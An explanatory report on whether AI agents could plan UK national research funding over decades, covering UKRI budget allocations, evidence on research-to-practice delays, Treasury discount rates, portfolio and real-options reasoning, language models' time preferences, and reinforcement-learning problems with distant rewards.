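# AI planning for decisions that take decades, with national research funding as the example

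## What does planning research over decades involve?

Governments pay for research whose benefits, if any, often arrive decades later. A national research funder divides a fixed sum among fields, institutions and types of research, and revises the division every few years. Planning over decades means choosing today's division based on its likely results in twenty or thirty years, and working out how to change it as new information comes in. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can now carry out long pieces of work with little supervision, which raises the questions of how much of this planning they could do and how anyone would find out whether they had done it well.

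### One budget and the people who divide it

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) is the largest public funder of research in the United Kingdom, with £38.6 billion to spend over the four financial years from 2026/27 to 2029/30. UKRI's *Budget allocations for UK Research and Innovation* traces this money to the 2025 Spending Review, in which the government fixed departments' budgets several years ahead and committed £86 billion to public research and development. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) received £58.5 billion of that and gave about two thirds of its share to UKRI. The rest of DSIT's share went to other bodies and programmes, including ARIA, a much smaller agency whose yearly budget will more than double to £400 million by 2029/30, according to the Campaign for Science and Engineering.

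UKRI then divides its money by purpose, in what it calls buckets.

| Bucket | Four-year total (£ million) | Main uses |
|---|---|---|
| Curiosity-driven research | 14,484 | Block grants to English universities; projects that researchers propose themselves |
| Strategic government and societal priorities | 8,320 | Programmes in fields such as AI, life sciences and clean energy |
| Supporting innovative companies | 7,366 | Help for firms to start and grow; turning research into products |
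| Enabling and strengthening UK R&D | 8,416 | Training, institutes, infrastructure, international subscriptions |

Several groups make the decisions. Ministers set the total and the broad priorities. UKRI's leadership decides the split between buckets and puts one senior executive in charge of each targeted programme. UKRI's *2026 budget allocations* explains that seven research councils, each covering a group of disciplines, provide the subject expertise and still run many of the programmes. The largest item, £8.9 billion in block grants, is given to universities with no set purpose, so universities make many of the final decisions.

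Only £3.3 billion, under 9 per cent of the total, is openly divided by discipline. The engineering and physical sciences council gets £1,170 million of it, the medical council £453 million and the arts and humanities council £167 million. UKRI no longer confirms an overall settlement for each council, according to Times Higher Education's *UKRI funding shake-up hands big rise to priority research areas* (2025). Shifts between fields are still visible in the strategic bucket. Over the four years, its yearly spending on AI rises from £143 million to £397 million and its yearly spending on life sciences falls from £286 million to £234 million, a change whose merits will not be clear for a long time.

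UKRI describes all these figures as a guide, and both the department that funds it and that department's budget have since changed. In July 2026 the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) announced a reorganisation of government that abolished DSIT, and Verdict's *The fall of DSIT* reports that research funding passed to a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. The October Budget cut departments' capital budgets, which include research, by a further 1 per cent for the three years to 2030. Coe's *The Budget* (2026) estimates that this and an earlier cut leave the new department about £1 billion short, and UKRI's share of the loss is still unsettled. In the same Budget, the government told UKRI to concentrate a separate £1 billion on "big bets" in priority regional clusters. In November, Times Higher Education's *Research England to close schemes in overhaul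 of targeted funding* reported the end of three university funds after six years of investment. The next spending review comes in 2027, and LBC's *Healey warns of more 'hard decisions' and departmental spending cuts* reports that the Chancellor has already signalled further cuts to departments' spending then.

### How long the results take

The best evidence on delay comes from health research, where people commonly quote an average of 17 years between research and clinical practice. *The answer is 17 years, what is the question* (Morris, Wooding and Grant, 2011) reviewed 23 papers on these delays and found that three had reached the number 17 by measuring different things. Balas and Boren measured the time from original research to use in practice by adding figures from separate studies of each stage. Grant's team traced five advances in the care of newborn babies back through four generations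 of cited papers. Three of the advances took 17 years, one took 13 and one took 21. Wratschko measured the time from a drug's discovery to its sale, and 17 years was the top of the range. Morris and colleagues suggest that the agreement may partly reflect the limits of citation indexes and people's memories, which make longer delays hard to measure.

The delays behind that average vary widely. In one set of drug histories in their review, the time between the enabling science and the market ranges from 11 to 67 years, with a mean of 28. In a study of manufactured products, including drugs, the gap between academic research and commercial sale was only seven years. A 17-year delay therefore fits few actual projects, and Morris and colleagues say that the habit of averaging "blindfolds" investment decisions. The delay a planner assumes also changes the estimated return. An earlier estimate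 for British heart research put the yearly return from health gains at 13 per cent with a 10-year delay, 9 per cent with 17 years and 6 per cent with 25.

In *How long does biomedical research take?*, Hanney, Castle-Clarke and colleagues (2015) traced seven interventions stage by stage, from discovery to the start of widespread use in Britain. This took from 18 years for early treatment services in schizophrenia to 49 years for cognitive behavioural therapy in depression.

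Screening for abdominal aortic aneurysms took 26 years to go from discovery to a screening programme. An abdominal aortic aneurysm is a swelling in the body's main artery that can burst and kill, and an ultrasound scan can find it before it bursts. The Medical Research Council, now part of UKRI, paid for a major part of the research. Hanney and colleagues' stage lengths imply that the discovery, meaning the point at which researchers had a defined intervention to test, came in about 1983. A study of screening in the community began in 1984 and reported in 1991. The first randomised trial began in 1989, before that report, and the first review of the research came 14 years later, in about 2003. The first national policy statement followed five years after the review, and the screening programme began a year after that, in about 2009. Some of these dates are estimates. More than half of the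 delay fell between the start of the trial and the first review, but researchers spent a good part of that time finding out whether screening saved lives, so shortening it might have been unwise.

Hanney and colleagues picked interventions that had reached patients, so their figures leave out failures, which are the usual outcome. *Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications* followed basic findings that had looked unusually promising when published. Five led to licensed clinical uses, and only one of those came into extensive use. Findings without a published human study after 10 to 12 years were unlikely ever to get one. For a funder, a project with no results after fifteen years may be slow or may have failed.

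Part of any delay between research and its application depends on how much people are willing to spend on shortening it. *From COVID-19 research to vaccine application* considers how a vaccine could arrive in 17 months instead of 17 years, given the effort that an emergency prompts.

### Three kinds of length

"Long-term" can mean at least three different things here, and discussions of AI mix them up constantly.

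The calendar horizon is the time between a decision and the last result that matters to it. For the aneurysm research it was at least 26 years. The task horizon is the working time a skilled person would need to complete a task. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, uses this measure to track how large a task an AI system can finish. The number of decisions is how many separate choices the planner makes.

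A task can be long by one of these measures and short by the other. Suppose an official must recommend whether £10 million should go to a screening trial or to a new imaging centre. She reads the two cases, checks some figures and writes two pages. The work takes an afternoon and involves one decision, but its calendar horizon is perhaps thirty years. A software engineer, by contrast, might spend a week repairing a large program. The task horizon is ten times longer or more, and the job contains hundreds of small choices, but the engineer knows by the end of the week whether the program runs.

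An AI system that can do a week of an engineer's work has shown that it can keep a long task on track when the computer reports its errors every few minutes. This is weak evidence that it can do an official's afternoon of work on research funding, where writing two pages is easy but being right about the 2050s is hard. Governments also get very little practice at these decisions. One that redivides its research budget every four years does so only seven or eight times in thirty years.

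### Agents, rewards and models of the world

In AI research, an agent is a system that chooses actions in sequence to reach a goal. Its policy is the rule that links each situation to an action. A funder's habit of cutting any programme that misses its targets would count as a policy in this sense, which is unrelated to government policy. The reward is a numerical score for what happened. In reinforcement learning, the agent acts, receives a reward and adjusts its policy to make actions that led to higher rewards more likely, usually over a great many rounds.

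Most of the agents that could plausibly help a research funder today are language model agents. A language model is a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, and it can then write, summarise and answer questions. With tools such as a search engine and a spreadsheet, and a memory that lasts between steps, it can work through a task of many steps. Such an agent has a good deal of general knowledge about research policy from its training, but no experience of dividing a budget and dealing with the consequences.

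To plan, an agent also needs a world model, a representation of how its actions change things. A funder's world model would have to predict, for example, how many physicists leave if physics grants fall by a tenth, and how many come back if the money does. Human officials have rough mental estimates, which are often wrong but which colleagues can dispute.

The last element is discounting, which means counting later benefits for less than earlier ones. At a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, a benefit of £100 in thirty years counts as about £41 today. At 7 per cent it counts as about £13. A difference of a few percentage points can therefore determine whether slow research seems worth funding. Reinforcement learning discounts in the same way, using a discount factor, γ (gamma), which multiplies the reward once for every step of delay. If each step is a year, a rate of 3 per cent corresponds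 to a γ of about 0.97.

### Advising, ranking and deciding

A funder can hand more or less of the work to an AI system. When the system advises, it gathers evidence, makes forecasts or tests a proposed budget for weak points, and people then divide the money. When it ranks, it puts applications or programmes in order, and people decide after seeing the list. When it decides, its allocation takes effect unless somebody steps in.

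In practice, an AI system meant only to rank applications or give advice can end up making decisions. If a panel receives 500 applications and has time to read only the top 50 on the system's list, the system has in effect decided the other 450, even if the panel is formally responsible for them. Advice can have the same effect if nobody has the time or confidence to disagree with it.

UKRI is taking a cautious approach to AI in grant assessment. Innovate UK's *UKRI modernises grant assessment for the age of AI* lists eight measures from October 2026, one of which is to explore AI-assisted assessment. This will start with a retrospective trial in which staff compare an AI system's assessments of past applications with the decisions that people made. UKRI's chief executive promises to keep "expert human judgement at the heart of every decision", and none of the eight measures gives AI a role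 in dividing money between buckets or fields. The trial can show whether an AI system's assessments match past panels' decisions, but not whether those decisions were good, which nobody knows yet for recent grants.

### What makes the planning hard

Planning research over decades is difficult for both AI and human planners for five reasons: results come late, the planner gets few tries, the world changes in the meantime, people disagree about the goal, and some choices are irreversible.

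When results take decades to arrive, a funder can't use them to correct its decisions in the usual way. A funder that backed the aneurysm study in 1984 and redivided its budget every four years would have done so about six times before the screening programme began. It would have had to base each of those decisions on something other than the final result.

People and reinforcement learning systems normally improve through repetition. A chess program can play another game under the same rules within seconds. Seven or eight research budgets in thirty years would offer little practice even if they were alike, and they are not. UKRI warns that readers cannot directly compare its new allocations with earlier ones, by sector or by council, because the method of dividing the money has changed.

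A plan's assumptions can also go out of date quickly. DSIT published its spending plans on 30 October 2025 and had ceased to exist within nine months. Even the length of the delays can change. Morris and colleagues cite a study which found that approval times for new drugs in Japan fell after the government changed its rules. Records of how research produced benefits in the 1980s therefore describe a somewhat different system.

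UKRI's mission is to advance knowledge, improve lives and drive growth, but it includes no rate for trading one of these goals against another. An AI system would need such a rate, or someone would have to make the judgement each time. The disagreement over goals also extends beyond science, because the recent capital cuts help pay for defence. *Future of UK physics threatened by 'ruinous' funding cuts* (Banks, 2026) reports that the Institute of Physics calls this year's UKRI cuts "ruinous", but a minister who puts defence or regional growth first could defend them using the same figures. Better forecasting would only partly resolve that disagreement.

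According to Banks, those cuts have also caused several significant international projects to be cancelled. A later government can restore the money in a single budget, but by then the foreign partners may have redesigned a project without Britain, and the people who knew how to build the British part may have taken other jobs.

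## What should a research portfolio maximise?

To judge whether an AI system has divided a research budget well, we need a measure of what makes one division better than another. Economists usually start with expected discounted benefit. They multiply the benefit of each possible result by its probability, discount it for the delay, and add up the results across all programmes. Several of the inputs are guesses, and some are moral judgements.

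### Two programmes and one discount rate

Suppose a funder with a budget M gives programme i a share wᵢ, where no share is negative and the shares add up to 1. If the programme produces a benefit Bᵢ after tᵢ years, the problem is to choose the shares that maximise

Σᵢ E[Bᵢ(wᵢM)] ÷ (1 + r)^tᵢ

E is the expected value (the average weighted by probability), and r is the yearly discount rate. The funder also limits risk, for example by capping the chance that the whole budget produces nothing useful.

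The first £10 million spent in a field usually does more good than the tenth £10 million, because funders pick the best proposals first. The budget is therefore best divided when moving a pound between any two programmes would gain nothing. If benefits rose in proportion to spending and the funder had no limit on risk, the whole budget would go to the programme with the highest benefit per pound.

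In an invented case, £100 million can fund either of two programmes. The applied one will produce benefits worth £160 million after five years. The basic one has a 10 per cent chance of producing benefits worth £4,000 million after 30 years and otherwise produces nothing, so its expected benefit is £400 million. The table shows the present value of each programme's expected benefit, meaning what it is worth today, at four discount rates.

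| Discount rate | Applied programme (£ million) | Basic programme (£ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 149 | 256 |
| 3% | 138 | 165 |
| 3.5% | 135 | 143 |
| 7% | 114 | 53 |

At a discount rate of 3.5 per cent the basic programme is slightly ahead, but at 7 per cent it is worth less than it costs. The ranking reverses at about 3.7 per cent, where (1 + r)^25 equals 400 ÷ 160. At 3.5 per cent, lowering the basic programme's chance of success from 10 per cent to 9 would also reverse it, and nobody can estimate the odds of a scientific breakthrough that precisely.

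### Spreading the risk

A funder that puts everything into the single basic programme has a 90 per cent chance of getting no benefit. If it instead splits the £100 million among ten basic projects, each with a 10 per cent chance of producing £400 million, the expected benefit is still £400 million. If the projects are independent, the chance that all of them fail is about 35 per cent (0.9¹⁰).

The projects may not be independent, though. Ten drug projects might all target the same protein, and if that protein does not cause the disease, all ten fail. In each row below, every project still has a 10 per cent chance of success overall.

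| Chance that the shared premise is right | Each project's chance if it is right | Chance that all ten fail |
|---|---|---|
| No shared premise | 10% | 35% |
| 50% | 20% | 55% |
| 20% | 50% | 80% |
| 10% | 100% | 90% |

In the last row, having ten projects gives the funder no protection. Adding more projects of the same kind doesn't help much. If they all depend on a premise that has an even chance of being right, a hundred projects would still all fail at least half the time.

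Mean-variance portfolio theory, which Harry Markowitz published in 1952, is a standard method for spreading risk across shares. The investor estimates each share's expected return, its standard deviation σ (how widely the return scatters around its average) and the correlation ρ between every pair of shares. The variance of the portfolio's return is ΣᵢΣⱼ wᵢwⱼσᵢσⱼρᵢⱼ, where wᵢ is the fraction of the money invested in share i. This variance is lower when the shares don't rise and fall together. For each level of expected return, the investor picks the mix with the lowest variance.

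This method suits research badly. Variance measures scatter in both directions, so it counts a huge success as a risk. If the basic programme's prize doubled to £8,000 million, its standard deviation would also double, from £1,200 million to £2,400 million. A funder trying to keep variance low might then drop the programme, although the most it could lose would still be £100 million. A limit on the chance of getting nothing comes closer to what funders worry about.

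A funder also lacks the inputs. Shares are priced every trading day, but nobody trades half-finished physics programmes, so a funder has no series of returns to work from. With 20 fields, it would need 190 correlations, one for each pair, and would have to estimate them from a handful of budgets whose results have mostly not arrived. Officials can more usefully ask which programmes depend on the same theory, machine or small group of specialists.

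### Where the discount rate comes from

The British government sets its discount rate in the Green Book, the Treasury's manual for appraising spending proposals. It uses a formula named after the economist Frank Ramsey, which HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026) gives in effect as

r = δ + μg + L

The Treasury's discount rate of 3.5 per cent a year has three parts. The first is pure time preference, δ, which is society's impatience and was set at 0.5 per cent. The second is the expected growth in consumption per person, g, multiplied by μ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its worth as people get richer. The Treasury set μ at 1, meaning that an extra pound does half as much good for someone twice as rich, and g at 2 per cent, so this part comes to 2 per cent. The third, L, is 1 per cent for catastrophes and other risks that appraisals normally leave out. More than half of the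 rate therefore depends on a forecast that people in the future will be better off.

The Treasury then commissioned an independent review from Freeman and Groom (2026), *Green Book Discount Rate Review*. They noted that the 2 per cent growth figure came from 1949 to 1999, and recommended 1.5 per cent. They also raised μ to 1.25 and subtracted 0.5 percentage points for rare economic disasters, because the prospect of a disaster makes saving more valuable. The formula then gives 1.875 per cent, which they rounded up to 2 per cent after comparing it with the yield on inflation-linked government bonds, expert opinion and other countries' practice. They added 1 percentage point for risk, on the grounds that public projects tend to bring the largest benefits when the economy is already doing well.

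The Chancellor confirmed the resulting 3 per cent headline rate in the October Budget. According to the University of York (2026), ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and another five in part, and will review the rate every five years. In the example, the new rate raises the basic programme's lead from about £8 million to about £27 million, although there is no new evidence about either programme.

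Freeman and Groom warn against taking the formula too literally, and the plausible ranges they give for its inputs support the warning. Combining the lowest values gives a rate of 1 per cent, including the addition for risk, and combining the highest gives about 4.1 per cent. Those extremes are unlikely, but the ranking of the two programmes reverses at 3.7 per cent, which lies between them.

For results further away, the Treasury uses lower rates. Each rate applies only to its own band of years.

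| Years from now | Guidance of February 2026 | Freeman and Groom's recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| 0–30 | 3.5% | 3.0% (now in force) |
| 31–75 | 3.0% | 2.5% |
| 76–125 | 2.5% | 2.25% |

A £1 benefit fifty years away counted as about 20p under the February schedule and would count as 25p under the recommended one. Beyond 125 years, Freeman and Groom would have officials drop the schedule and analyse the effects on people's welfare directly, because small errors in the rate compound into very large ones.

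Discount rates fall as the time horizon lengthens because nobody knows the right long-run rate. Suppose it is equally likely to be 1 per cent or 5 per cent forever. £1 received in a hundred years is worth 37p today in the first case and less than 1p in the second. The average is about 19p, which corresponds to a rate of 1.7 per cent, below the 3 per cent midpoint. Over 30 years, the same calculation gives 2.4 per cent. The rate is lower over the longer period because the low-rate case accounts for more of the average.

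### Paying in stages

So far the funder has paid the whole £100 million at the start. Funders can often pay in stages instead, so that they can expand, delay or stop a programme once they know more. This choice is called a real option.

Suppose the basic programme needs £20 million now for a pilot and £80 million in year five. The programme's premise has an even chance of being right, and the pilot will show whether it is. The programme has a 20 per cent chance of producing its £4,000 million in year 30 if the premise is right, and no chance if it is wrong. At a 3 per cent discount rate, a funder that commits to both payments has an expected net gain of about £76 million. A funder that makes the second payment only if the pilot confirms the premise gives up nothing when the premise is right and saves £80 million when it is wrong, so its expected net gain is about £110 million.

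This assumes that the pilot's result is never wrong. If it led the funder to reject a sound premise more than about a quarter of the time, the funder would do better to ignore the pilot and fund the project in full. Early reviews of slow research can easily go wrong in this way. A five-year review of the aneurysm work that began in 1984 would have come two years before the first study reported results.

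Stopping a programme can also be hard to undo. A funder that closes a laboratory loses the chance to expand it later, which it could have preserved by paying to keep a small team going. An ordinary present-value calculation leaves out the value of that chance. Freeman and Groom recommend real-options methods for irreversible choices, including lock-in, where an earlier choice has become very costly to reverse.

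Martin Weitzman's *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979) deals with a related question, the order in which to try things. A searcher faces several closed boxes, each with a known cost of opening and a known spread of possible prizes, and can keep only one prize. Weitzman gives each box a reservation value, the prize in hand that would leave the searcher indifferent between opening that box and stopping. The best rule is to open boxes in descending order of reservation value, and to stop when the best prize so far is larger than the reservation value of every closed box.

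Suppose two possible treatments for one disease each cost £10 million to test. The safe one will be worth either £60 million or £100 million, with equal chances. The long shot has a 10 per cent chance of being worth £400 million and is otherwise worthless. The safe treatment is worth twice as much on average, but its reservation value is £80 million and the long shot's is £300 million, because with £300 million already in hand, a 10 per cent chance of gaining another £100 million would just cover the cost of the test. A funder that tests the long shot first, and the safe treatment only if the long shot fails, gains £93 million on average, compared with £70 million from testing the safe treatment alone.

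Weitzman's rule therefore gives funders a good reason to try risky ideas early when tests are quick. It fits slow research less well, because his searcher waits for the result of each box before doing anything else. If the long shot took 30 years, its reservation value at a discount rate of 3 per cent would fall from £300 million to about £10 million. A real funder can start both tests at once and use the safe treatment in the meantime. The rule also requires known probabilities, which funders planning decades ahead rarely have.

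### What research has returned

Past returns might supply some of the missing numbers. *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation* (Jones and Summers, 2022) treats the whole economy as one project rather than following separate ideas through it, since one firm's gain may be a rival's loss. Suppose each year's research costs a share x of national income and permanently raises income by a fraction g. At a discount rate r, that gain has a present value of g ÷ r, so the ratio of benefit to cost is g ÷ (r × x). With American growth of 1.8 per cent, research spending of 2.7 per cent of income and a discount rate of 5 per cent, the ratio is about 13.

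That credits research with all economic growth, which is generous. Marginal Revolution's *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation* (2020), a blog post about the work, gives a more cautious estimate that also counts new capital investment as a cost. This raises the cost to 6.7 per cent of income and lowers the ratio to 5.3, equivalent to a return of 27 per cent a year. Counting better health or gains in other countries would raise the ratio again. Allowing for delay would lower it, to about 2.3 if every benefit arrived 17 years after the spending. Jones and Summers make their own allowances for delay and still conclude that the benefits are many times the costs.

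Other economists have looked for cases in which funding changed for reasons unrelated to how promising the science was. Azoulay and colleagues' *Public R&D Investments and Private-Sector Patenting* (2019) used the peer-review rules of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, which give some research areas more money than others whose grant applications score similarly. An extra $10 million of NIH funding led to about 2.7 more patents at private firms. This is better evidence of cause and effect than a calculation for a whole economy, but patents vary widely in value, and some are worth nothing. Fieldhouse and Mertens' *The Returns to Government R&D* studied changes in American federal research budgets since the Second World War, and estimated returns of well over 100 per cent a year on research outside defence.

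The three methods measure different things, so a planner can't simply average their figures. All of them support spending more on research in total. They are much less useful for dividing a fixed sum between physics and medicine, because an average return over a whole economy doesn't show what another £10 million would achieve in either field. An AI planner therefore shouldn't treat 27 per cent as the expected return on a particular programme.

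### Whose benefit counts

HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026) states that it does not set the government's objectives. Somebody else has to set them, and many of the choices are hidden in numbers that look technical.

One such choice is how to compare gains to rich and poor people. Coefficient Giving, an American grant-making organisation, made a rough estimate that a dollar of research spending does 45 times as much good as a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year. A dollar given to someone on $500 a year does about 100 times as much good, and the organisation's threshold for grants in health and wellbeing is about 1,000 times. Research spending therefore looks excellent to a finance minister who counts domestic returns, but mediocre to a donor who could help the poorest people anywhere.

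The same issue arises within a country. Freeman and Groom would also use their value of 1.25 for μ to compare people alive today. An extra pound then counts 2.4 times as much for someone with half the income, so a £50 million benefit in a poor region would outrank a £100 million benefit in a region twice as rich. Freeman and Groom found that government departments use these weights inconsistently. If the Treasury applied them throughout, some of the argument about regional research funding would become an argument about the value of μ.

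Funders also have to decide which risks deserve extra weight. Freeman and Groom recommend a discount rate of only 1.5 per cent for projects that act as insurance for society, such as pandemic preparedness, because the benefits come when people most need them. If the Treasury agreed that the basic programme was insurance, its present value would rise from £165 million to £256 million, so its advocates would have a strong reason to describe it that way.

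Health raises a similar problem. The February guidance discounted effects on health and life at 1.5 per cent, because an extra year of life is worth no less to people who have become richer. In York Health Economics Consortium's *The Social Discount Rate Shift*, Hayden Holmes adds that people can't save health as they save money, and that many would accept slightly worse health now for better health later. Freeman and Groom would instead put a price on health, raise that price by about 2 per cent a year and discount the result like everything else. This gives almost the same answer, but it moves the judgement from the discount rate to the price of health, where fewer people may notice it.

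The most disputed choice is pure time preference (δ), which counts people less because they are born later. The Stern Review of 2006, a British government report on the economics of climate change, rejected it where a policy permanently transfers wealth from future people to present ones. The February guidance therefore told officials to repeat their calculations without δ for proposals lasting more than 50 years. Leaving out δ raises the value of a benefit in year 50 by about a quarter. Freeman and Groom want to end this second calculation and publish the undiscounted benefits year by year, so that people can debate fairness separately. That would give ministers one clear figure, but they could more easily quote it without the yearly benefits.

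AI can help show which goals a research portfolio is relevant to. Aristodemou, Appelt and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the relevance of R&D funding towards societal goals*, trained a model on researchers' judgements of how their work related to the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals. They used it to classify project descriptions in an OECD database and compare funding portfolios, including basic research. The method measures relevance to a goal, and a relevant project may still achieve nothing. People still have to decide how much weight to give each goal.

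### The time preferences of language models

If officials ask a language model to rank research programmes and give it no discount rate, its ranking will still reflect some trade-off between early and late results. Researchers try to measure that trade-off by asking models to choose between a smaller sum soon and a larger one later.

Mazeika and colleagues' *Utility Engineering* (2025) found that the choices of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, fitted a hyperbolic curve, as people's choices often do. Under hyperbolic discounting, a sum A after D years is worth A ÷ (1 + kD), where k measures impatience. A planner that discounts this way can reverse its own plans. With k at 0.1, the applied programme is worth £107 million today and the basic one £100 million, so the planner picks applied work. If both programmes start ten years from now, the figures are £64 million and £80 million, so it picks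 basic work. It would therefore plan to fund basic research in ten years, then switch to applied work when the time came. A constant discount rate never causes this reversal. The Treasury's falling schedule can cause a mild version of it, because each new appraisal starts the schedule again at year zero.

Later tests suggest that many models have no stable discount rate. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) varied the sums and the delays to see whether models became more willing to wait when waiting paid more. Most, including several that reason at length before answering, did not show the consistent pattern that ordinary discounting requires. Some of these models had only four to seven billion parameters, and the sums were under $100, so larger models might do better with a public budget.

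It is also unclear whose preferences the answers express. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) includes an exchange in which a model had to choose between 20 cents in four weeks and slightly less money sooner. The model then wrote that it had no preferences of its own and had estimated how a typical impatient person would choose. A model's account of its own reasoning is weak evidence, but if this one is accurate, a funder who relies on such answers could end up planning thirty years of research around the impatience that volunteers show in psychology experiments.

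*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) uses forced choices of this kind because they separate preference from planning. This makes preference easier to measure, but a funder needs to know what an agent does when it has to plan. The delays in these tests are also short. *EconEvals* (2025), which infers an interest rate from choices between $100 now and a larger sum later, uses delays of at most five years.

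*EconEvals* also includes a test closer to what a funder would want, in which the prompt states an interest rate and the model must choose accordingly. At 3 per cent, $100 now is equivalent to about $116 in five years, so a model that follows the instruction should wait for $120 but not for $110. A funder could run the same check with research programmes and thirty-year delays.

Even an agent that passes could favour quick results in other ways. It might assign distant benefits too low a probability, or stop looking for them after year 20. The official 3 per cent discount rate would then apply to figures the agent had already skewed. Officials could detect some of this bias by having the agent list every benefit with its date and probability, and doing the discounting themselves.

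## Why is it hard to learn from results decades away?

A research project may take thirty years to produce results, and by then many other decisions and events have also affected them. This makes it hard for an agent to learn what research is worth through reinforcement learning, in which it would fund projects, see what they produce and adjust its choices.

### How much a late reward counts

A reinforcement learning agent tries to maximise its return, which is the sum of all later rewards, each discounted for its delay. From step t, the return is

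Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

A discount factor γ gives the rewards at successive steps the weights 1, γ, γ² and so on, which add up to 1/(1−γ). Researchers call this sum the effective horizon and use it as a rough measure of how far ahead an agent looks.

With monthly steps and a γ of 0.99, the effective horizon is 100 months, or just over eight years. Later rewards still count, but one 30 years away keeps only about 2.7 per cent of its weight (0.99³⁶⁰). For it to keep half its weight, γ has to be about 0.998, which makes the effective horizon roughly 500 months.

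With monthly steps, a γ of 0.99 amounts to a discount rate of nearly 13 per cent a year. The Treasury's 3 per cent rate corresponds to a monthly γ of about 0.9975. At 0.99, the basic programme's expected £400 million in year 30 would be worth £11 million today, and the applied programme's £160 million in year five would be worth £88 million. Each programme costs £100 million, so the agent would reject both. With yearly steps, the same γ would leave the 30-year reward with 74 per cent of its weight. Anyone who copies a discount factor from another project therefore needs to check how long that project's steps were.

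Setting the discount factor γ very close to 1 gives distant results more weight in the agent's choices, but it doesn't help the agent learn which decisions lead to those results.

### Passing the reward back

Suppose a project goes through eight budget rounds, four years apart, and pays off in year 30. For each round, the agent keeps an estimate V of the benefit still to come. Temporal-difference learning, one of the two basic methods, updates the estimate after every step:

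V(now) ← V(now) + α × [reward + γV(next) − V(now)]

The term in brackets is the agent's error, which is the reward it has just received plus the future reward it now expects, minus the reward it expected before. The learning rate α sets the fraction of this error that the agent corrects in each update. In this example, α is 0.1, γ is 1 for simplicity, the final reward is 100 and every estimate starts at zero.

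During the first project, the agent receives no reward for seven rounds and leaves its estimates unchanged. After the last round it receives 100 and raises that round's estimate from 0 to 10. During the second project, the seventh round's estimate rises to 1 because the round after it is now estimated at 10. The reward's effect moves back one round per project, reaching the first round during the eighth project and raising its estimate to 0.000001. The first round's estimate passes 50, half its true value, only after about 77 projects, even though every project succeeds.

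*RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) proves that, in more complicated problems, the number of updates this method needs to correct its errors can grow exponentially with the number of delay steps.

A computer can make learning from distant results easier by replaying the record of one finished project many times, or by using TD(λ), a method that passes some of the reward directly to earlier steps. These methods save computing time and make better use of each record, but they can't show whether the first decision caused the success or whether the project would have succeeded anyway.

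### Who deserves the credit

The other basic method, Monte Carlo learning, waits until the project ends and uses the actual return. This avoids relying on estimates that are wrong at first, but returns vary widely from one project to the next. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a tutorial, gives the example of a robot that takes ten actions before reaching its goal. The simplest version of the method makes all ten actions more likely, including any that were useless. A funder that learned this way from a successful 30-year project would become more likely to repeat all eight of its budget decisions, even if one of them had nearly ended the project.

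Working out which earlier decision caused a later result is called credit assignment. It gets harder as the delay grows because more things happen in between. Suppose an early decision raises a project's final benefit by one unit on average, and each later year adds random variation with a standard deviation of one unit. The variance is 1 after one year and 30 after 30 years, if the years are independent. The number of projects needed to detect the decision's effect is proportional to the variance, so the funder needs thirty times as many after 30 years as after one.

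Discounting makes this worse by giving recent actions more credit than distant ones. *Towards Causal Credit Assignment* (2022) objects that this treats closeness in time as a sign of relevance, which is wrong whenever an early action causes a late reward. In the aneurysm research, discounting would give most of the credit to the officials who launched the screening programme and little to whoever funded the first study in 1984.

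Arjona-Medina and colleagues proposed a fairer way to divide the reward among actions. Their method trains a second model to predict the final return from the full record of an episode (one complete attempt at a task). It then rewards each action by how much that action changed the prediction. If the predicted benefit of the aneurysm research jumped from 20 to 70 when a trial reported fewer deaths, that step would receive a reward of 50 immediately. The method learned exponentially faster than TD(λ) on artificial tasks with delayed rewards. It also improved scores on video games, most clearly where rewards came late.

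The second model has to learn from completed episodes, however, so training it means waiting for enough projects to finish. A funder with reason to trust early measurements could train it on those instead. Researchers are still looking for better methods. *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (2026), which tries to identify the steps that caused a reward, describes the weak signal from late rewards as a long-standing obstacle.

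### Two cycles since 1950

A research funder set up in 1950 has completed two 30-year cycles, from 1950 to 1980 and from 1980 to 2010. The third ends in 2040. The funder has started projects every year, so it has far more than two finished projects to study. But projects that began in 1970 and 1971 went through the same recessions and changes of government, so they don't provide independent evidence. For questions about the whole budget, such as whether to favour physics over medicine, the funder has roughly two cycles of experience to learn from.

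Questions about individual projects are easier, although the numbers are still large. Suppose a funder wants to know whether a new way of choosing projects raises the success rate from 10 per cent to 15. It assigns projects to the old and new methods at random. It accepts a 5 per cent chance of seeing a difference where none exists, and a 20 per cent chance of missing a real one. The standard formula for the number of projects in each group is

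n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

If the new method raised the success rate from 10 to 15 per cent, each group would need about 680 projects. A funder that started 70 projects a year in each group would need almost ten years to start them all, and would have the last results about 40 years after it began. If the rate rose only to 12 per cent, each group would need more than 3,800 projects.

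These figures assume that the projects succeed or fail independently. If the projects in each group came in clusters of 20 that shared a theory or a machine, a correlation of only 0.05 between outcomes within a cluster would nearly double the number of projects needed. The calculation also gives every success equal weight, but the benefits of research often come from a few very large successes.

In 2018, two researchers conjectured that the number of episodes, or attempts, an agent needs must grow as some power of the episode's length. Kakade and colleagues refuted this for problems small enough to list every situation in a table, provided that the total reward stays on the same scale however long the episode is. Long problems may therefore not need many more attempts than short ones, but each of a funder's attempts still takes 30 years.

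### When small errors build up

An agent with a good world model could avoid most of the waiting by trying out decisions in the model. But small errors in the model build up over time. Suppose a funder's model predicts that 2 per cent of physicists will leave the country each year after a cut in grants, and the true figure is 3 per cent. The model is off by one physicist in a hundred after one year, but after 30 years it predicts that 55 of the original hundred remain, when the real number is 40.

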